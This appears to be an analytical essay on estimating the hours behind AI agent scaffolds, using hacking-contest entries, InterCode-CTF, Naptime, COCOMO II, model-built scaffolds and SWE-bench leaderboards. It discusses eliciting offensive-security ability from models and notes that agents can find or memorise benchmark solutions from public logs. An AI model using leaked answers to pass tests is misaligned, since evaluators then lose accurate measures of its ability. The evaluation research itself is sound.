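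Someone who understood any of these problems could probably have fixed it quickly. Finding the problem often takes longer, and requires someone to read the records of failed runs. A team that borrows a scaffold also gets its builders' fixes, but has to find any new problems itself.

Anthropic's results also show that few contests are suitable for comparing scaffolds. Claude solved nothing in PlaidCTF or the qualifying round for DEF CON, two of the hardest contests it entered. Two scaffolds that both scored zero there would be as hard to compare as two that both scored 19 out of 20. In a contest hosted by Airbnb, Claude solved 13 of 30 challenges in the first hour and only two more in the next two days. Challenges of that middling difficulty leave room for a different scaffold to score higher or lower.

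### Switching scaffolds in the middle of a contest

By November 2025, contests of this kind had attracted many more AI teams. Hack The Box registered 156 of them for its NeuroGrid contest, alongside 1,337 human teams. In *Neurogrid CTF*, one entrant, 0ca (2025), describes in unusual detail moving from a home-made scaffold to borrowed ones. The account lists which setup solved each challenge but gives no hours.

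0ca started with their own scaffold, BoxPwnr, which already worked with Hack The Box, and adapted it to the contest's protocol for starting machines and submitting flags. BoxPwnr solved eight challenges with a free model, Grok-4.1-fast, and ten more with stronger models. 0ca then worked interactively with Cursor, a commercial code editor with a built-in agent, and solved another five before the cost became too high. Claude Code solved three more. On the last day, 0ca tried OpenAI's Codex for the first time, and it solved four, two of them rated hard. The entry finished fifth, with 38 of 45 flags.

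Codex's four successes took little new effort but built on a large amount of inherited effort. They can't be attributed to the scaffold alone, because Codex also came with a different model, GPT-5.1-codex. The switch to Claude Code is slightly more informative, because 0ca had already used Claude Sonnet 4.5 with both BoxPwnr and Cursor. 0ca credits Claude Code's "superior harness" for the three extra solutions. But the easier challenges had already been solved by then, and another attempt with the same scaffold might have solved some of the three anyway. To separate these effects, 0ca would have had to run every setup on every challenge from the start, which is roughly what they recommend for next time.

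Time spent supervising an agent also counts as fresh effort, since evaluators do it to get a better result. 0ca solved no challenges by hand, but watched for when Claude Code or Codex gave up and prompted them to try something else. CAI's team also supervised its agent lightly during the first contest in March. Supervision should be reported separately from time spent on the scaffold, because an engineer builds a feature once, whereas someone has to supervise every run. A person who suggests a new approach may also be contributing some of the ability the contest is meant to measure in the model.

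A contest with 156 AI teams could provide much better evidence than the two figures from March. The organisers would only need to ask each team, when it registers, which scaffold and model it uses, how many hours it has spent, and what it borrowed. The answers would still be self-reported, and teams would still choose their own methods, but researchers could compare many teams that used the same model and started from the same scaffold.

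### Five weeks on InterCode-CTF

Palisade recorded the length of an earlier elicitation project in weeks. The project used InterCode-CTF, a set of 100 hacking challenges at high-school level. Palisade later wrote that other researchers had reported scores of up to 40% for GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, and that five weeks of elicitation raised the score to 92%.

In *Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents* (Turtayev, Petrov and colleagues, 2024), GPT-4o improved more than the summary suggests. The 40% was the score of an older model, GPT-4, in the benchmark's original tests. With the original agent and one attempt at each challenge, GPT-4o solved 26 of 85. (Turtayev and colleagues left out 15 challenges that no longer worked, needed unavailable internet resources or required vision.) With their final agent and up to five attempts at each, GPT-4o solved 79, which is the 92%. Their best result, 81 of 85,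 used a second model, o1-preview, for planning.

Five weeks is calendar time. Turtayev and colleagues credit one person with designing and carrying out the experiments, and others with contributing ideas, direction and writing. If that person worked on nothing else, the fresh effort was about 200 hours plus the others' time, but it could easily have been less.

The team copied and repaired InterCode's software for running the challenges, and built on its original agent, which already showed the model the task and its recent commands and asked for the next one. Their most successful change was adopting ReAct, a published method in which the model writes its reasoning before each action. They also moved the agent to Kali Linux, installed existing security tools that the model had tried to use, and switched on a feature of OpenAI's interface that makes a model answer in a fixed format. The idea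 of allowing repeated attempts had precedents in work at Google.

A cumulative count would have to include the hours behind all of these, but those hours are not on record. The example still shows how much a team can gain from adapting free parts. Turtayev and colleagues used a simpler agent than EnIGMA, with no interactive tools, and did better than EnIGMA's 72 out of 100 challenges. The gap is smaller than 95% against 72%, because the 95% excludes 15 challenges that count toward EnIGMA's score. If those all count as failures, their best agent scores 81%.

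They also tested the best agent with one part removed at a time. It solved eight fewer challenges when they removed the fixed answer format and went back to InterCode's way of reading commands, the largest drop from any change to the scaffold. It solved three fewer without the planning step, and three fewer without the extra software packages. An engineer can turn on the answer format in minutes, whereas planning took the team several rounds of design.

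Another part of the gain required no engineering. With the original agent, GPT-4o solved 26 challenges when it had one attempt at each and 43 when it had ten. The team also spent some of the five weeks on work that did not end up in the final agent. They built a more elaborate version that explored several lines of attack in parallel, hoping it would solve the last few challenges, but it did no better.

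Turtayev and colleagues worried that the models might have seen some answers in training. When they told an agent to submit flags without solving the challenges, it got nine right, although seven of those seemed easy. Memorised answers could have inflated the final score, but they explain the improvement from 26 to 79 less convincingly, because the model was the same throughout.

### A rerun with no hours

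A few months earlier, Google's security team Project Zero had achieved an even larger improvement on CyberSecEval 2, a set of security tests from Meta. Glazunov and Brand (2024) reran two parts of it using a scaffold called Naptime, and the top score rose from 5% to 100% on one part and from 24% to 76% on the other.

Meta had given each model a program's source code and asked for a single answer, with no room to reason or way to test ideas. Naptime let a model think at length, look through the code, run scripts and use a debugger, and it checked each solution automatically. For the top scores, models also had up to 20 attempts. The published figures for GPT-4 Turbo can be used to separate the effect of the scaffold from that of the extra attempts. In the table, the scores for the memory corruption tests come from a corrected version, and all of them use the same improved method of detecting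 success.

| GPT-4 Turbo | Buffer overflow tests | Memory corruption tests |
|---|---|---|
| Meta's prompt, one attempt | 2% | 26% |
| Meta's prompt, 20 attempts | 20% | 32% |
| Naptime, one attempt | 71% | 32% |
| Naptime, 20 attempts | 100% | 55% |

On the buffer overflow tests, the scaffold clearly made most of the difference. On the memory corruption tests, one attempt with Naptime was no better than 20 attempts with Meta's prompt, and Naptime with 20 attempts reached 55%. The better-known 76% dates from before Glazunov and Brand removed an easy, unintended solution from some of the tests. Meta had reported 16% for GPT-4 Turbo, not the 24% used in the usual comparison.

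Glazunov and Brand do not say how many hours they worked. They had been developing Naptime since the middle of 2023, about a year before they published the results, but the number of people involved is unknown. Their main goal was to find flaws in real software, rather than to optimise for Meta's benchmark. Most of the work behind the 100% was therefore inherited from their own project, and the new work was connecting Naptime to the tests, correcting some of them and running the models. A team without Naptime would have had far more work to do.

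The same inherited hours helped a weaker model very little. GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 19% on the buffer overflow tests after 20 attempts with Meta's prompt, and 21% with Naptime. Glazunov and Brand suspected that smaller models struggled partly because the prompt did not include the fact that they needed to find and exploit a vulnerability. When they added one sentence stating this, the score of Gemini 1.5 Flash, a small Google model, rose from 26% to 72%. The sentence would have taken a minute to write, but they only knew it was missing because they had read the records of the failed runs.

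## Estimating the hours behind a scaffold when nobody logged them

Most scaffold builders, including Glazunov and Brand, never publish their hours, so anyone counting the inherited effort has to estimate it from other evidence, such as the code's history, its length, what people would pay for it, or what they would spend to rebuild it. The history is a patchy record of the work people did. The other evidence mostly relates to replacement effort, the time it would take to build something equally good today, which can be much less than the original took.

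### Commits and contributors

Most public scaffolds are kept in repositories that store every commit, which is a saved set of changes, along with its author, time and altered lines. There are two common ways to estimate hours from commits. One is to group each author's commits into working sessions and add an allowance for work done before each session's first commit. The other is to count the months in which each author was active and multiply by an assumed number of hours per month.

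The two methods can give very different totals. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two people each committed changes to a scaffold in five different months, and four others each did so in one month. That makes 14 active person-months, or about 2,100 hours if everyone worked full-time and about 430 if they worked one day a week. Suppose the same commits form 90 sessions, with an average of two and a half hours between the first commit and the last. Adding an hour's allowance to each session gives a total of 315 hours. The commit history doesn't show which figure is right.

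Both methods miss work that never reached the repository, such as reading failed runs, trying prompts by hand, or developing the scaffold privately before its release. Some teams also combine weeks of changes into a single commit. But the history also includes documentation, menus and automatic updates unrelated to elicitation.

The method can be checked against a real case in which both the code and its cost are known. In *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?*, Lehmann and Vahdati (2026) had AI models write 27 scaffolds for ARC-AGI-3, a set of games whose rules the player has to discover. Each model revised its scaffold twice, and the researchers saved all three versions. The median first version had 2,161 lines of Python, including tests, and the median revision added or removed 449 lines.

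Nobody wrote or edited any of the code in these scaffolds by hand, and the model calls for writing and revising it cost about $50 per scaffold. If someone found one of the scaffolds online with its three versions as three commits, counting sessions would give an estimate of a few hours. Counting active time could give about a month of full-time work, or 152 hours, because the experiment ran for 29 days. People did spend time designing the experiment and building the environment the models worked in, but the scaffold's own history would not record that time.

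A scaffold with known human hours would be a better test for older code. CAI is a good candidate because its code is public and its team reported about 500 developer-hours. Comparing that figure with each method's estimate from the commits up to March 2025 would show how far off the method is, at least for one team's habits.

### Lines of code

Software engineers have long estimated effort from the size of a program. A widely known model is COCOMO II, short for Constructive Cost Model. The USC Center for Software Engineering's *COCOMO II Model Definition Manual* (2000) gives this formula:

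effort in person-months = 2.94 × (thousands of lines)^*E* × *M*

*M* is the product of several multipliers, such as one for required reliability, which all equal 1 for an average project. The exponent *E* is 0.91 plus 0.01 times the sum of five "scale factors", which describe how familiar the work is, how flexible the requirements are, how well the team has resolved its main risks, how well people cooperate and how mature their methods are. At the middle ("nominal") ratings, the factors add up to 18.97, so *E* is about 1.10. The Center fitted the model to 161 projects and assumes 152 working hours in a month.

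For a 100-line scaffold at nominal settings, the effort is 2.94 × 0.1^1.10, or about 0.23 person-months. That is roughly 35 hours.

The formula is far outside its usual range here. In the manual's main example, a program of 100,000 lines, moving all five scale factors from best to worst raises the estimate from 194 person-months to 832. Below 1,000 lines the same change lowers the estimate, because the formula measures size in thousands of lines and a larger exponent makes a number below one smaller. By the formula, a perfectly organised team would need 55 hours for 100 lines and a chaotic one only 27. The 35 hours is therefore at best a rough guide to how long it takes to design, write and test 100 ordinary lines.

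An estimate based on line count also leaves out the work of learning that 100 lines would be enough. The minimal Mini-SWE-Agent does well on software repair, but its designers could draw on years of other people's experience with more elaborate agents. Someone has to find out that a planning module adds nothing before they can confidently leave it out, yet deleting it lowers the line count. If a month of experiments reduces a scaffold from 1,000 lines to 100, COCOMO II assigns less effort to the result than to the original.

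Under the manual's partial remedy, the estimator adds discarded lines to the delivered ones when changing requirements force a team to throw code away. If we extend this rule to failed ideas, a 100-line scaffold with 900 discarded lines counts as 1,000 lines, or about 447 hours. This still leaves out ideas that people rejected before writing any code.

For borrowed code, COCOMO II converts the borrowed lines into an equivalent number of new ones. The estimator first works out how much of the code the team is adapting:

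*A* = 0.4 × (% of design changed) + 0.3 × (% of code changed) + 0.3 × (integration work, as a % of the normal amount)

Two allowances come on top. One, between 0 and 8 points, is for finding and assessing the code. The other is for understanding it. It applies only if the team changes the code, and it depends on how clear the code is (*S*, from 10 for very clear to 50 for very obscure) and how unfamiliar the programmer is with it (*U*, from 0 to 1). As long as *A* is 50 or less:

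equivalent new lines = borrowed lines × [assessment + *A* × (1 + 0.02 × *S* × *U*)] / 100

When *A* is above 50, the bracket becomes assessment + *A* + *S* × *U*. Another term removes code that a tool translates automatically, because the manual estimates the effort for that code separately.

Suppose a team borrows a 2,000-line scaffold of average clarity (*S* = 30). The team changes 5% of the design and 10% of the code, and needs 20% of the usual integration work, so *A* is 2 + 3 + 6 = 11. With 4 points for assessment and a programmer who has never seen the code, the bracket is 4 + 11 × 1.6 = 21.6, so the 2,000 lines count as 432 lines. The table compares this with other cases, all at nominal settings.

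| Scaffold | Equivalent new lines | Estimated hours |
|---|---|---|
| 100 new lines | 100 | 36 |
| 100 new lines, after discarding 900 | 1,000 | 447 |
| 2,000 new lines | 2,000 | 958 |
| 2,000 borrowed lines, unchanged, at 5% | 100 | 36 |
| 2,000 borrowed lines, adapted by someone who knows them well | 300 | 119 |
| 2,000 borrowed lines, adapted by a newcomer | 432 | 178 |

The bottom three rows estimate only the effort of adapting the code, which belongs to the borrower's fresh hours. To estimate the work behind the borrowed code, the estimator has to apply the basic formula to all 2,000 lines. This gives 958 hours, assuming the code took an average amount of effort to write.

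The 5% in the unchanged case comes from an analysis of nearly 3,000 reused modules at NASA, which found that reusing a module usually takes about that much effort even when nobody alters the code. Small changes also took disproportionate effort, partly because programmers have to recheck the connections between modules. For example, changing two modules out of ten affects 17 of the 45 possible connections.

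This floor looks too high for modern scaffolds. In the March 2025 hacking contest, Imperturbable's team spent 17 hours building on EnIGMA and Claude Code. At 5%, a team could adopt only about 1,000 lines in that time, and the two products together are almost certainly far longer. A team can now install a large agent and start using it without understanding most of its code.

### What a buyer offers

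Hours can also be estimated from prices if the buyer discloses an hourly rate. In late 2024, AISI offered bounties for new tests of whether AI agents can carry out risky tasks on their own. It expected to pay £100–200 per development hour, and said that a successful task would earn £3,000–15,000, with more for exceptional work. The implied range is 15 hours (the smallest payment at the highest rate) to 150 hours (the largest payment at the lowest rate). If small payments went with low rates and large ones with high rates, the range would be 30 to 75 hours.

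These figures describe what AISI was willing to pay for, which may differ from the hours people worked. The payment depended partly on how well a task met the judging criteria, so two tasks that took equally long could earn different amounts. Applicants whose finished tasks failed the criteria would not get the bounty, though everyone who reached the building stage received £2,000 for computing. If three people each worked 60 hours and only one succeeded, the bounty would reflect only 60 of the community's 180 hours.

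The bounties for tasks are also little help in estimating the hours behind a scaffold. AISI wanted to buy or license scaffolds that improved planning, execution and coding and would run in Inspect, but it set out the payment terms for them separately. At the hourly rates for tasks, a 500-hour scaffold would cost £50,000–100,000. But a seller who can license the same code to several customers might accept much less from each, and one with the only scaffold that works on some important task could ask for more, even if it took a weekend to write.

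### Rebuilding it once, or once per user

Economists have tried to value open-source software, which raises the same problem of shared work on a much larger scale. In *The Value of Open Source Software*, Hoffmann, Nagle and Zhou (2024) estimate that recreating the most widely used packages once would cost $4.15 billion, which they call the supply-side value. Whitacre (2024), in *Questioning the Value of Open Source Software*, quotes Nagle's explanation that this figure assumes open source still exists, but the packages have been deleted and society has to rewrite them.

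The demand-side value is $8.8 trillion, about 2,100 times the supply-side value. Both figures are replacement costs. The supply-side estimate counts the cost of building each package once, while the demand-side estimate counts it for every firm that uses the package, as if each had to build its own version.

For the hypothetical scaffold that ten teams use, the supply-side value would be the 150 hours needed to rebuild it once, and the demand-side value would be the 1,500 hours needed for every team to rebuild it. The $8.8 trillion demand-side estimate overstates what sharing saves if some firms would otherwise have bought an alternative or managed with a simpler tool.

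Neither value estimates the hours the original builders spent. According to Tidelift's *Eight Trillion Dollars*, the researchers valued the software by the size of its code bases. Like COCOMO II, this method would therefore give a short scaffold a low value however much research went into it.

Hoffmann and colleagues also estimate that 5% of open-source developers create 96% of the demand-side value. This estimate is about value rather than hours, but it is a good reason not to multiply a repository's contributor count by an average number of hours, since many contributors may have fixed only one typo.

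### When a model writes the scaffold

All these methods assume that people write the code. Automatic tools were already a problem for COCOMO II in 2000. Its manual describes a project that converted old COBOL software, mostly by automatic translation, in 35 person-months, while the model predicted 152.

The gap is far wider for the ARC-AGI-3 scaffolds. At nominal settings, COCOMO II gives about 1,040 hours for the median first version of 2,161 lines. The model calls used to code the first versions cost $608 in total, about $23 each. The manual's rule for code generators is to count the instructions people give them, not the code they produce. Lehmann and Vahdati gave each model a prompt of about fifteen sentences, plus some documentation. If each sentence counts as a line, the estimate falls to about four hours.

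But a scaffold with 2,161 lines of code is not necessarily a good one. ARC-AGI-3 is scored out of 100 and gives credit for completing levels in few moves compared with people. On 20 games that the models had no access to while building, the first versions averaged 24.5, with a range from 0 to 97. Tycho, a scaffold that people developed with AI help, scored 100 on the same 20 games with Anthropic's Opus 5. Scaffolds that Opus 5 built for itself, at the same reasoning setting, averaged 40 after two revisions. The comparison is somewhat unfair, since Tycho's developers used all the public games to choose their approach, and Tycho makes many more model calls per game. Still, the complete scaffold that $23 bought usually could not replace the best human-steered work.

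Testing the first versions of the scaffolds on the games cost $6,750, or $250 per scaffold, about eleven times as much as writing the code. An estimate of replacement effort should include this testing because a team that skips it cannot know whether its rebuilt scaffold is as good as the original.

*Evo-Bench* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can improve a scaffold that a different model will use. Nine models each started with a bare loop that could only run commands and submit an answer. Each had up to 20 rounds and 48 hours to improve it, using results from 160 practice tasks in web search, office work and general agent work. Huang and colleagues then scored the final scaffolds on 448 other tasks, always using DeepSeek-V4-Flash to do the tasks. For comparison, they ran three specialised human-built scaffolds, one for each kind of work.

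| Who improved the scaffold | Cost of that model's calls | Score | Share of the gap to human-built scaffolds closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody (starting loop) | – | 29.7 | 0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Under $1 | 39.1 | 53% |
| GLM-5.2 | Under $40 | 43.5 | 78% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Over $500 | 46.3 | 93% |
| People | Unknown | 47.5 | 100% |

So model-built scaffolds provided half the benefit of the human-built ones for less than a dollar, excluding the cost of running DeepSeek-V4-Flash on the practice tasks. Most of the gain came from web search, where the starting loop scored 11.7, the best model-built scaffold 46.5 and the human-built one 46.7. The models mainly had to add standard tools that were missing, such as those for searching the web and cleaning up pages. Office tasks needed specialised procedures, and the best model raised the score only from 38.4 to 41.7, compared with 43.9 for the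 human-built scaffold.

The gains are probably larger than they would be on ordinary tasks, because Huang and colleagues kept only tasks on which better scaffolds had led to better scores. They also ran each experiment only once, so the difference between 46.3 and 47.5 may be noise.

### The falling price of a 2024 hour

A coding agent can now write, for cents, a web-search tool or a parser for a model's commands that took a person an hour in 2024. That hour still counts as inherited effort, but replacing it may take only a few minutes of checking. Suppose the hypothetical 500-hour scaffold now takes 15 hours of a person's time to rebuild rather than 150. Its replacement count for one evaluation drops from 170 hours to 35, while its cumulative count stays at 520.

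Rebuilding a scaffold takes less time than developing it did, partly because coding now takes less work and partly because the person rebuilding it can skip what failed. An engineer with a coding agent and the paper by Turtayev and colleagues might reproduce that team's five weeks of work on InterCode-CTF in a day, though nobody seems to have timed this.

Newer models may also not need the old scaffold. The scaffolds that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra built for itself scored between 92.6 and 97.6 on the 20 unseen games, but Lehmann and Vahdati point out that Astra scores 99.9 on the official ARC-AGI-3 leaderboard with a simple scaffold that preserves its reasoning between moves. For that model and those games, the replacement effort for an elaborate scaffold is close to zero, no matter how many hours people once spent building one.

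This makes old estimates of replacement effort unreliable for judging what outsiders can do. If evaluators concluded in 2024 that a criminal would need 150 hours to copy a private scaffold, they should redo the estimate with current coding agents, and record the date and the agent they assumed. They should also report the cost of model calls separately from people's hours, because converting $500 of calls into hours of labour would hide that someone with money and little skill can now buy part of what used to require an engineer.

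### Scaffolds tuned to the wrong thing

A model that repeatedly revises a scaffold can tune it to the practice tasks without making it better in general. In the ARC-AGI-3 study, each model received results from five practice games between versions. Lehmann and Vahdati ran all 81 versions on those five games and on 20 unseen ones, for 2,025 evaluations. After two revisions, scores rose by an average of 8.42 points on the practice games and 2.80 points on the unseen ones. The 95% interval for the unseen games runs from −1.44 to 7.35, so the average benefit could be useful or zero. Fifteen scaffolds improved and twelve got worse.

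Some of those changes are luck. When Lehmann and Vahdati ran one unchanged scaffold ten times, its scores ranged from 43 to 55. But the models also erred by never keeping an earlier version, even though they were allowed to. Choosing whichever of the three versions did best on the practice games would have raised the average gain on the unseen games to 4.53 points, with an interval from 0.81 to 8.68. The researchers thought of this rule after seeing the results, so it needs a fresh test.

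Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, found no general improvement on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of command-line work. They let three models revise a scaffold using 45 tasks, chose the best version using ten more, and tested it on 34 new ones. The average score was 63.2% both before and after the revisions. Their starting scaffold was as bare as the one in *Evo-Bench*, but they suggest that a command line and a basic prompt are already enough for most of the Terminal-Bench tasks that models can solve, which would leave little for revisions to add.

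The same researchers got large gains on ARC-AGI-3 by letting the agent revise its scaffold separately for each game while playing it. With Claude Opus 4.8, the average score rose from 43.3 to 77.5. Each resulting scaffold suits only one game, so another team could reuse the method but would have to redo the tuning.

Scaffolds may also fail to carry over to other models. Lehmann and Vahdati gave scaffolds built by GPT-5.6 Sol to two weaker models from the same family, and the weaker models did no better than with their own. *Evo-Bench* did not test whether a finished scaffold works with other models. Huang and colleagues describe the improved scaffolds as transferable because scores rose with three different models doing the tasks, but they repeated the whole improvement process for each model. This shows that the process works with several models, although in one of the repeats GLM-5.2's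 score on general tasks fell from 73.4 with the starting loop to 46.9 with a scaffold that Qwen3.7-Max had revised for it.

Automatic revision also adds many changes to a scaffold's history that are not improvements. *Towards Direct Evaluation of Harness Optimizers via Priority Ranking* (2026) examines 150 scaffolds produced by automatic revision and classes 45–48% of the revision steps as harmful, with people verifying the judgments. Of the errors outside the prompts, 94% remained in the final scaffold. An evaluator who borrows such a scaffold inherits these errors and may need more hours to find them. A long commit history from a model is therefore even weaker evidence of quality than one from people, and the borrower learns more by comparing the scaffold with a bare loop on a few of the new tasks.

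## Community work on a shared benchmark: the SWE-bench leaderboards

People also build on one another's scaffolds, and SWE-bench has one of the best public records of this. The benchmark has 2,294 tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. Each task starts from a real issue, such as a bug report, that the project's developers later fixed. An agent receives the issue and the code and must write its own fix, called a patch. Tests the agent has not seen determine whether the patch works, and the score is the percentage of issues resolved.

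Most teams use one of two smaller sets. SWE-bench Lite has 300 issues and leaves out those with vague descriptions or complicated fixes. SWE-bench Verified has 500, and according to the SWE-bench website, human annotators checked that each has a clear description, correct tests and enough information to solve it. Both sets have public leaderboards. The organisers also compare models using a single minimal scaffold, mini-SWE-agent, but most teams that enter choose their own scaffold.

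The Princeton University group that created the benchmark also made the first entries. Its program used a standard text search to find files that looked relevant, and a model then wrote a patch. This program never resolved more than 7% of Verified. The group then released SWE-agent, an open scaffold that uses the ReAct method. Its main addition was a set of commands designed for models to search, view and edit files, with a checker that immediately reports syntax errors in edits. SWE-agent resolved 22.4% of Verified with GPT-4 and, by mid-2025, 66.6% with a newer model, so much of the rise in scores since the GPT-4 entry is due to better models.

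### Who entered, and what they shared

Martinez and Franch (2025), in *Dissecting the SWE-Bench Leaderboards*, tried to find out who was behind every entry up to 17 July 2025 and how each system worked. They read the files that came with each submission, followed its links, searched the web for the system's name and looked through the submitters' LinkedIn posts. They found 79 entries on Lite and 99 on Verified. Many teams entered the same system on both boards or with several models, so the 178 entries represent 80 distinct approaches from 71 submitters.

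Companies made 97 of the entries, universities 45, and partnerships between the two (including university spin-offs) another 23. Companies with fewer than 50 employees made 50 entries on their own. The scaffold's code was public for 53 entries on Lite and 52 on Verified, or 59% of all entries. Closed entries had a higher median score on both leaderboards, but the top entry on each was open.

*What's in a Benchmark?* (Martinez and Franch, 2026), a later version of the study, extended the count to 133 entries on Verified by September 2025. It found open-source work behind 97% of the Verified entries from individual universities, compared with 45% of those from small companies and 32% of those from publicly traded ones. Any family tree of these scaffolds will therefore include a much larger share of the academic scaffolds than of the commercial ones.

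### Lines of descent

Martinez and Franch describe these connections and others. The scores are not a fair comparison of the changes, because the teams used different models.

| Earlier scaffold | Later entry | What the later team did | Resolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agentless | Agentless + RepoGraph | Added a map of how parts of the code depend on one another | 29.7% of Lite |
| Agentless | OrcaLoca | Replaced the step that locates the fault | 41.0% of Lite |
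| Agentless | PatchPilot | Improved the way it reproduces bugs, and added a step for refining patches | 64.6% of Verified |
| PatchPilot | Co-PatcheR | Trained small models to do separate steps | 46.0% of Verified |
| SWE-agent | DARS | Let the agent go back and try alternatives at important decisions | 47.0% of Lite |
| SWE-agent | Nebius AI | Trained models on SWE-agent's successful runs | 40.6% of Verified |
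| Moatless | SIMA | Tried 13 ways of organising a team of agents | 27.7% of Lite |
| Anthropic's minimal scaffold | Augment Agent | Substituted a public planning tool and added voting | 65.4% of Verified |

Agentless has the most visible descendants. It uses a fixed procedure, rather than an agent, to locate the fault, write several patches and test them. PatchPilot extended Agentless's bug-reproduction step so that a model could repeatedly correct its own reproduction script. Co-PatcheR then divided PatchPilot's work among small models, so its cumulative effort includes the work on Agentless and PatchPilot as well as its own team's hours. Co-PatcheR scores lower than PatchPilot, but its developers were aiming to use much smaller models.

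A new component can take a lot of work and raise the score very little. OrcaLoca resolved 123 of the 300 Lite issues, one more than the version of Agentless that its team started from. DARS and Agentless + RepoGraph both use RepoGraph, so a combined count of the hours behind them should include the work on RepoGraph only once.

Three companies also form a chain of inherited designs. Anthropic entered its models with a command line, a file editor and a planning tool whose details it did not publish. Augment Code, a small company, built on this design with a public planning tool. It also generated several patches for each issue and used OpenAI's o1 to choose the one that most of the others agreed with. Augment Agent led the Verified board in March 2025, and Augment Code released the agent's code. ByteDance's TRAE team adopted the voting method but found that it did worse as the number of patches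 grew. They replaced it with an agent that groups equivalent patches and checks the most common one by running code. TRAE led the board in July with 75.2%.

TRAE's developers learned from using Augment's voting method, but their final system no longer contains it. Anyone estimating TRAE's inherited effort from its code would miss this contribution.

OpenHands, another widely used open scaffold, builds on a published design called CodeAct. The developers of Skywork-SWE, which has its own entry on the leaderboard, used OpenHands to test models. Moatless was especially useful to people working alone. The only two entries from individual developers, SIMA and Aegis, both built on it. Aegis's developer described Aegis as a side project for learning about agents.

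Entrants do not have to explain how they got their results, so there may be more connections than the table shows. Martinez and Franch could not classify the design of 26 of the 178 entries. One of these, Isoform, took the lead on Lite in January 2025 with 55% without disclosing its design or its model. It may have been original, or a lightly modified copy of an open scaffold. Martinez and Franch defend the lenient rule because it lets companies take part without revealing trade secrets. The organisers could probably keep most of that benefit while asking entrants to name the public components they used.

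### The best of many attempts

Counting only the winning team's hours would leave out most of the work that made its score possible. Some of that work is in the code the team borrowed, and some is in other people's failed experiments, which the team can read about and avoid repeating. Refact.ai, which reached 74.4% on Verified, removed a step in which a model criticised its own patch, because running tests worked better. Warp's developers tried separate agents for planning and testing before returning to a single main agent. CodeStory dropped an elaborate search method because it took too long.

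Suppose, with invented numbers, that each of the 80 approaches took 300 hours. The winner's fresh effort is 300 hours and the whole community's is 24,000. The hours that helped the winner fall somewhere in between, since some teams published nothing useful and others duplicated one another's work. The 24,000 hours are a reasonable measure of how much searching people did before someone reached the top score.

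Communities can also pass on mistaken lessons. *AI Agents That Matter* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2024) re-evaluated scaffolds that had reported leading scores on HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems. The scaffolds used techniques such as debugging and reflecting on mistakes. A much simpler method did about as well. If the code failed the example tests, it asked the model again, up to five times, with slightly more randomness each time. One of the elaborate scaffolds cost more than 50 times as much to run, and developers who borrowed its techniques because of its score might have gained nothing. However, an agent can use HumanEval's example tests to decide when to stop retrying, whereas SWE-bench hides the tests used for scoring, so retrying may not work as well there.

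The top score also benefits from luck. Suppose every team has an equally good scaffold. On Verified, each one always resolves the same 150 issues, never resolves another 150, and has an even chance on each of the remaining 200. The average entry resolves 250 issues, with a standard deviation of √(200 × 0.5 × 0.5), or about 7.1 issues. If *n* teams enter and their luck is independent, then approximately:

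expected best result = 250 + 7.1 × *c*(*n*)

Here *c*(*n*) is the expected value of the largest of *n* random draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

| Equally good entries | *c*(*n*) | Expected best result | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 250 issues | 50.0% |
| 2 | 0.56 | 254 | 50.8% |
| 10 | 1.54 | 261 | 52.2% |
| 50 | 2.25 | 266 | 53.2% |
| 100 | 2.51 | 268 | 53.5% |

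If 100 equally good scaffolds were entered, luck would put the best score about 3.5 percentage points above their expected score. Most of that increase comes from the first ten entries, and real entries differ in quality, so only a few compete for first place. Luck of this size cannot explain the gap between the median score on Verified (46.9%) and the top score (75.2%). But a rerun could easily change the order of the leaders, since TRAE, Refact.ai and Anthropic resolved 376, 372 and 366 issues respectively.

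The number of public entries may also understate the number of attempts. The SWE-bench instructions let teams score their systems on their own computers, so a team could run its system five times and submit only the best result. With the numbers above, doing so would add about 1.6 points to the score on average.

Smaller tests are much noisier. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (Zhang, Motaali and colleagues, 2026) reports two runs of Claude Sonnet 4.6 on the same 15 tasks from τ-bench, in which an agent serves a simulated customer. The model, scaffold and settings were the same, but the score rose from 73% to 87% because two tasks went from failure to success.

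The top entry on a large leaderboard is still useful evidence of what a model can do with good elicitation, because dozens of teams have searched for a better scaffold, which is more than any single evaluator could manage. An evaluator who runs the winning scaffold again should expect a slightly lower score.

### Tuning to public tasks

Rerunning a benchmark removes the effect of luck on a score, but not the effect of tuning to the test. Everyone can read the SWE-bench issues, so a team can try a change, check its score and keep the change if the score goes up. Some of these changes would help with any software, but others suit only the 12 projects in the benchmark, and anyone who borrows the scaffold gets both kinds. The scaffolds that models revised for ARC-AGI-3 likewise improved more on the practice games than on unseen ones. The usual remedy is to keep some tasks secret, but Kapoor and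 colleagues found in 2024 that many agent benchmarks had too few secret tasks or none.

It is hard to say how much tuning has inflated SWE-bench scores. Martinez and Franch suggest that SWE-bench may overestimate what models can do, because OpenHands with Gemini 2.5 Pro resolved only about 20% on Skywork-SWE, a collection of 10,169 other Python tasks. But the new tasks could be harder, so measuring the inflation would require old and new issues of matched difficulty.

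Two other problems could inflate the scores of newly written scaffolds as well as borrowed ones. Weak tests sometimes accept wrong patches, and Martinez and Franch cite an analysis that found this raised scores by an average of 6.2 percentage points. That is more than the gain from luck among 100 equal entries in the example above. Models may also have seen the issues and their solutions in training, since many are older than the models. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025), a checklist for benchmark designers, gives Verified no credit on this point because it found no discussion of measures to prevent such exposure. SWE-bench-Live, a related project, tries to solve the problem by continually adding recent issues.

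Sharing results can leak answers. SWE-bench entrants submit logs of their runs, which help other teams learn what went wrong but also contain successful solutions. *Glasseek* (2026), a study of web-search agents, distinguishes answers that a model memorised in training from answers that an agent finds online during the test. Its examples of the latter include agents finding records of how earlier agents had solved the same tasks. A model could memorise solutions from a benchmark's public logs in training, or an agent could find them there during the test.

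### Test examples in an official scaffold

A borrowed scaffold can contain test material. One of τ-bench's four official scaffolds is "few-shot", meaning its prompt includes completed tasks for the model to imitate. Zhang and colleagues warn in an appendix that these examples overlap with the benchmark's test tasks.

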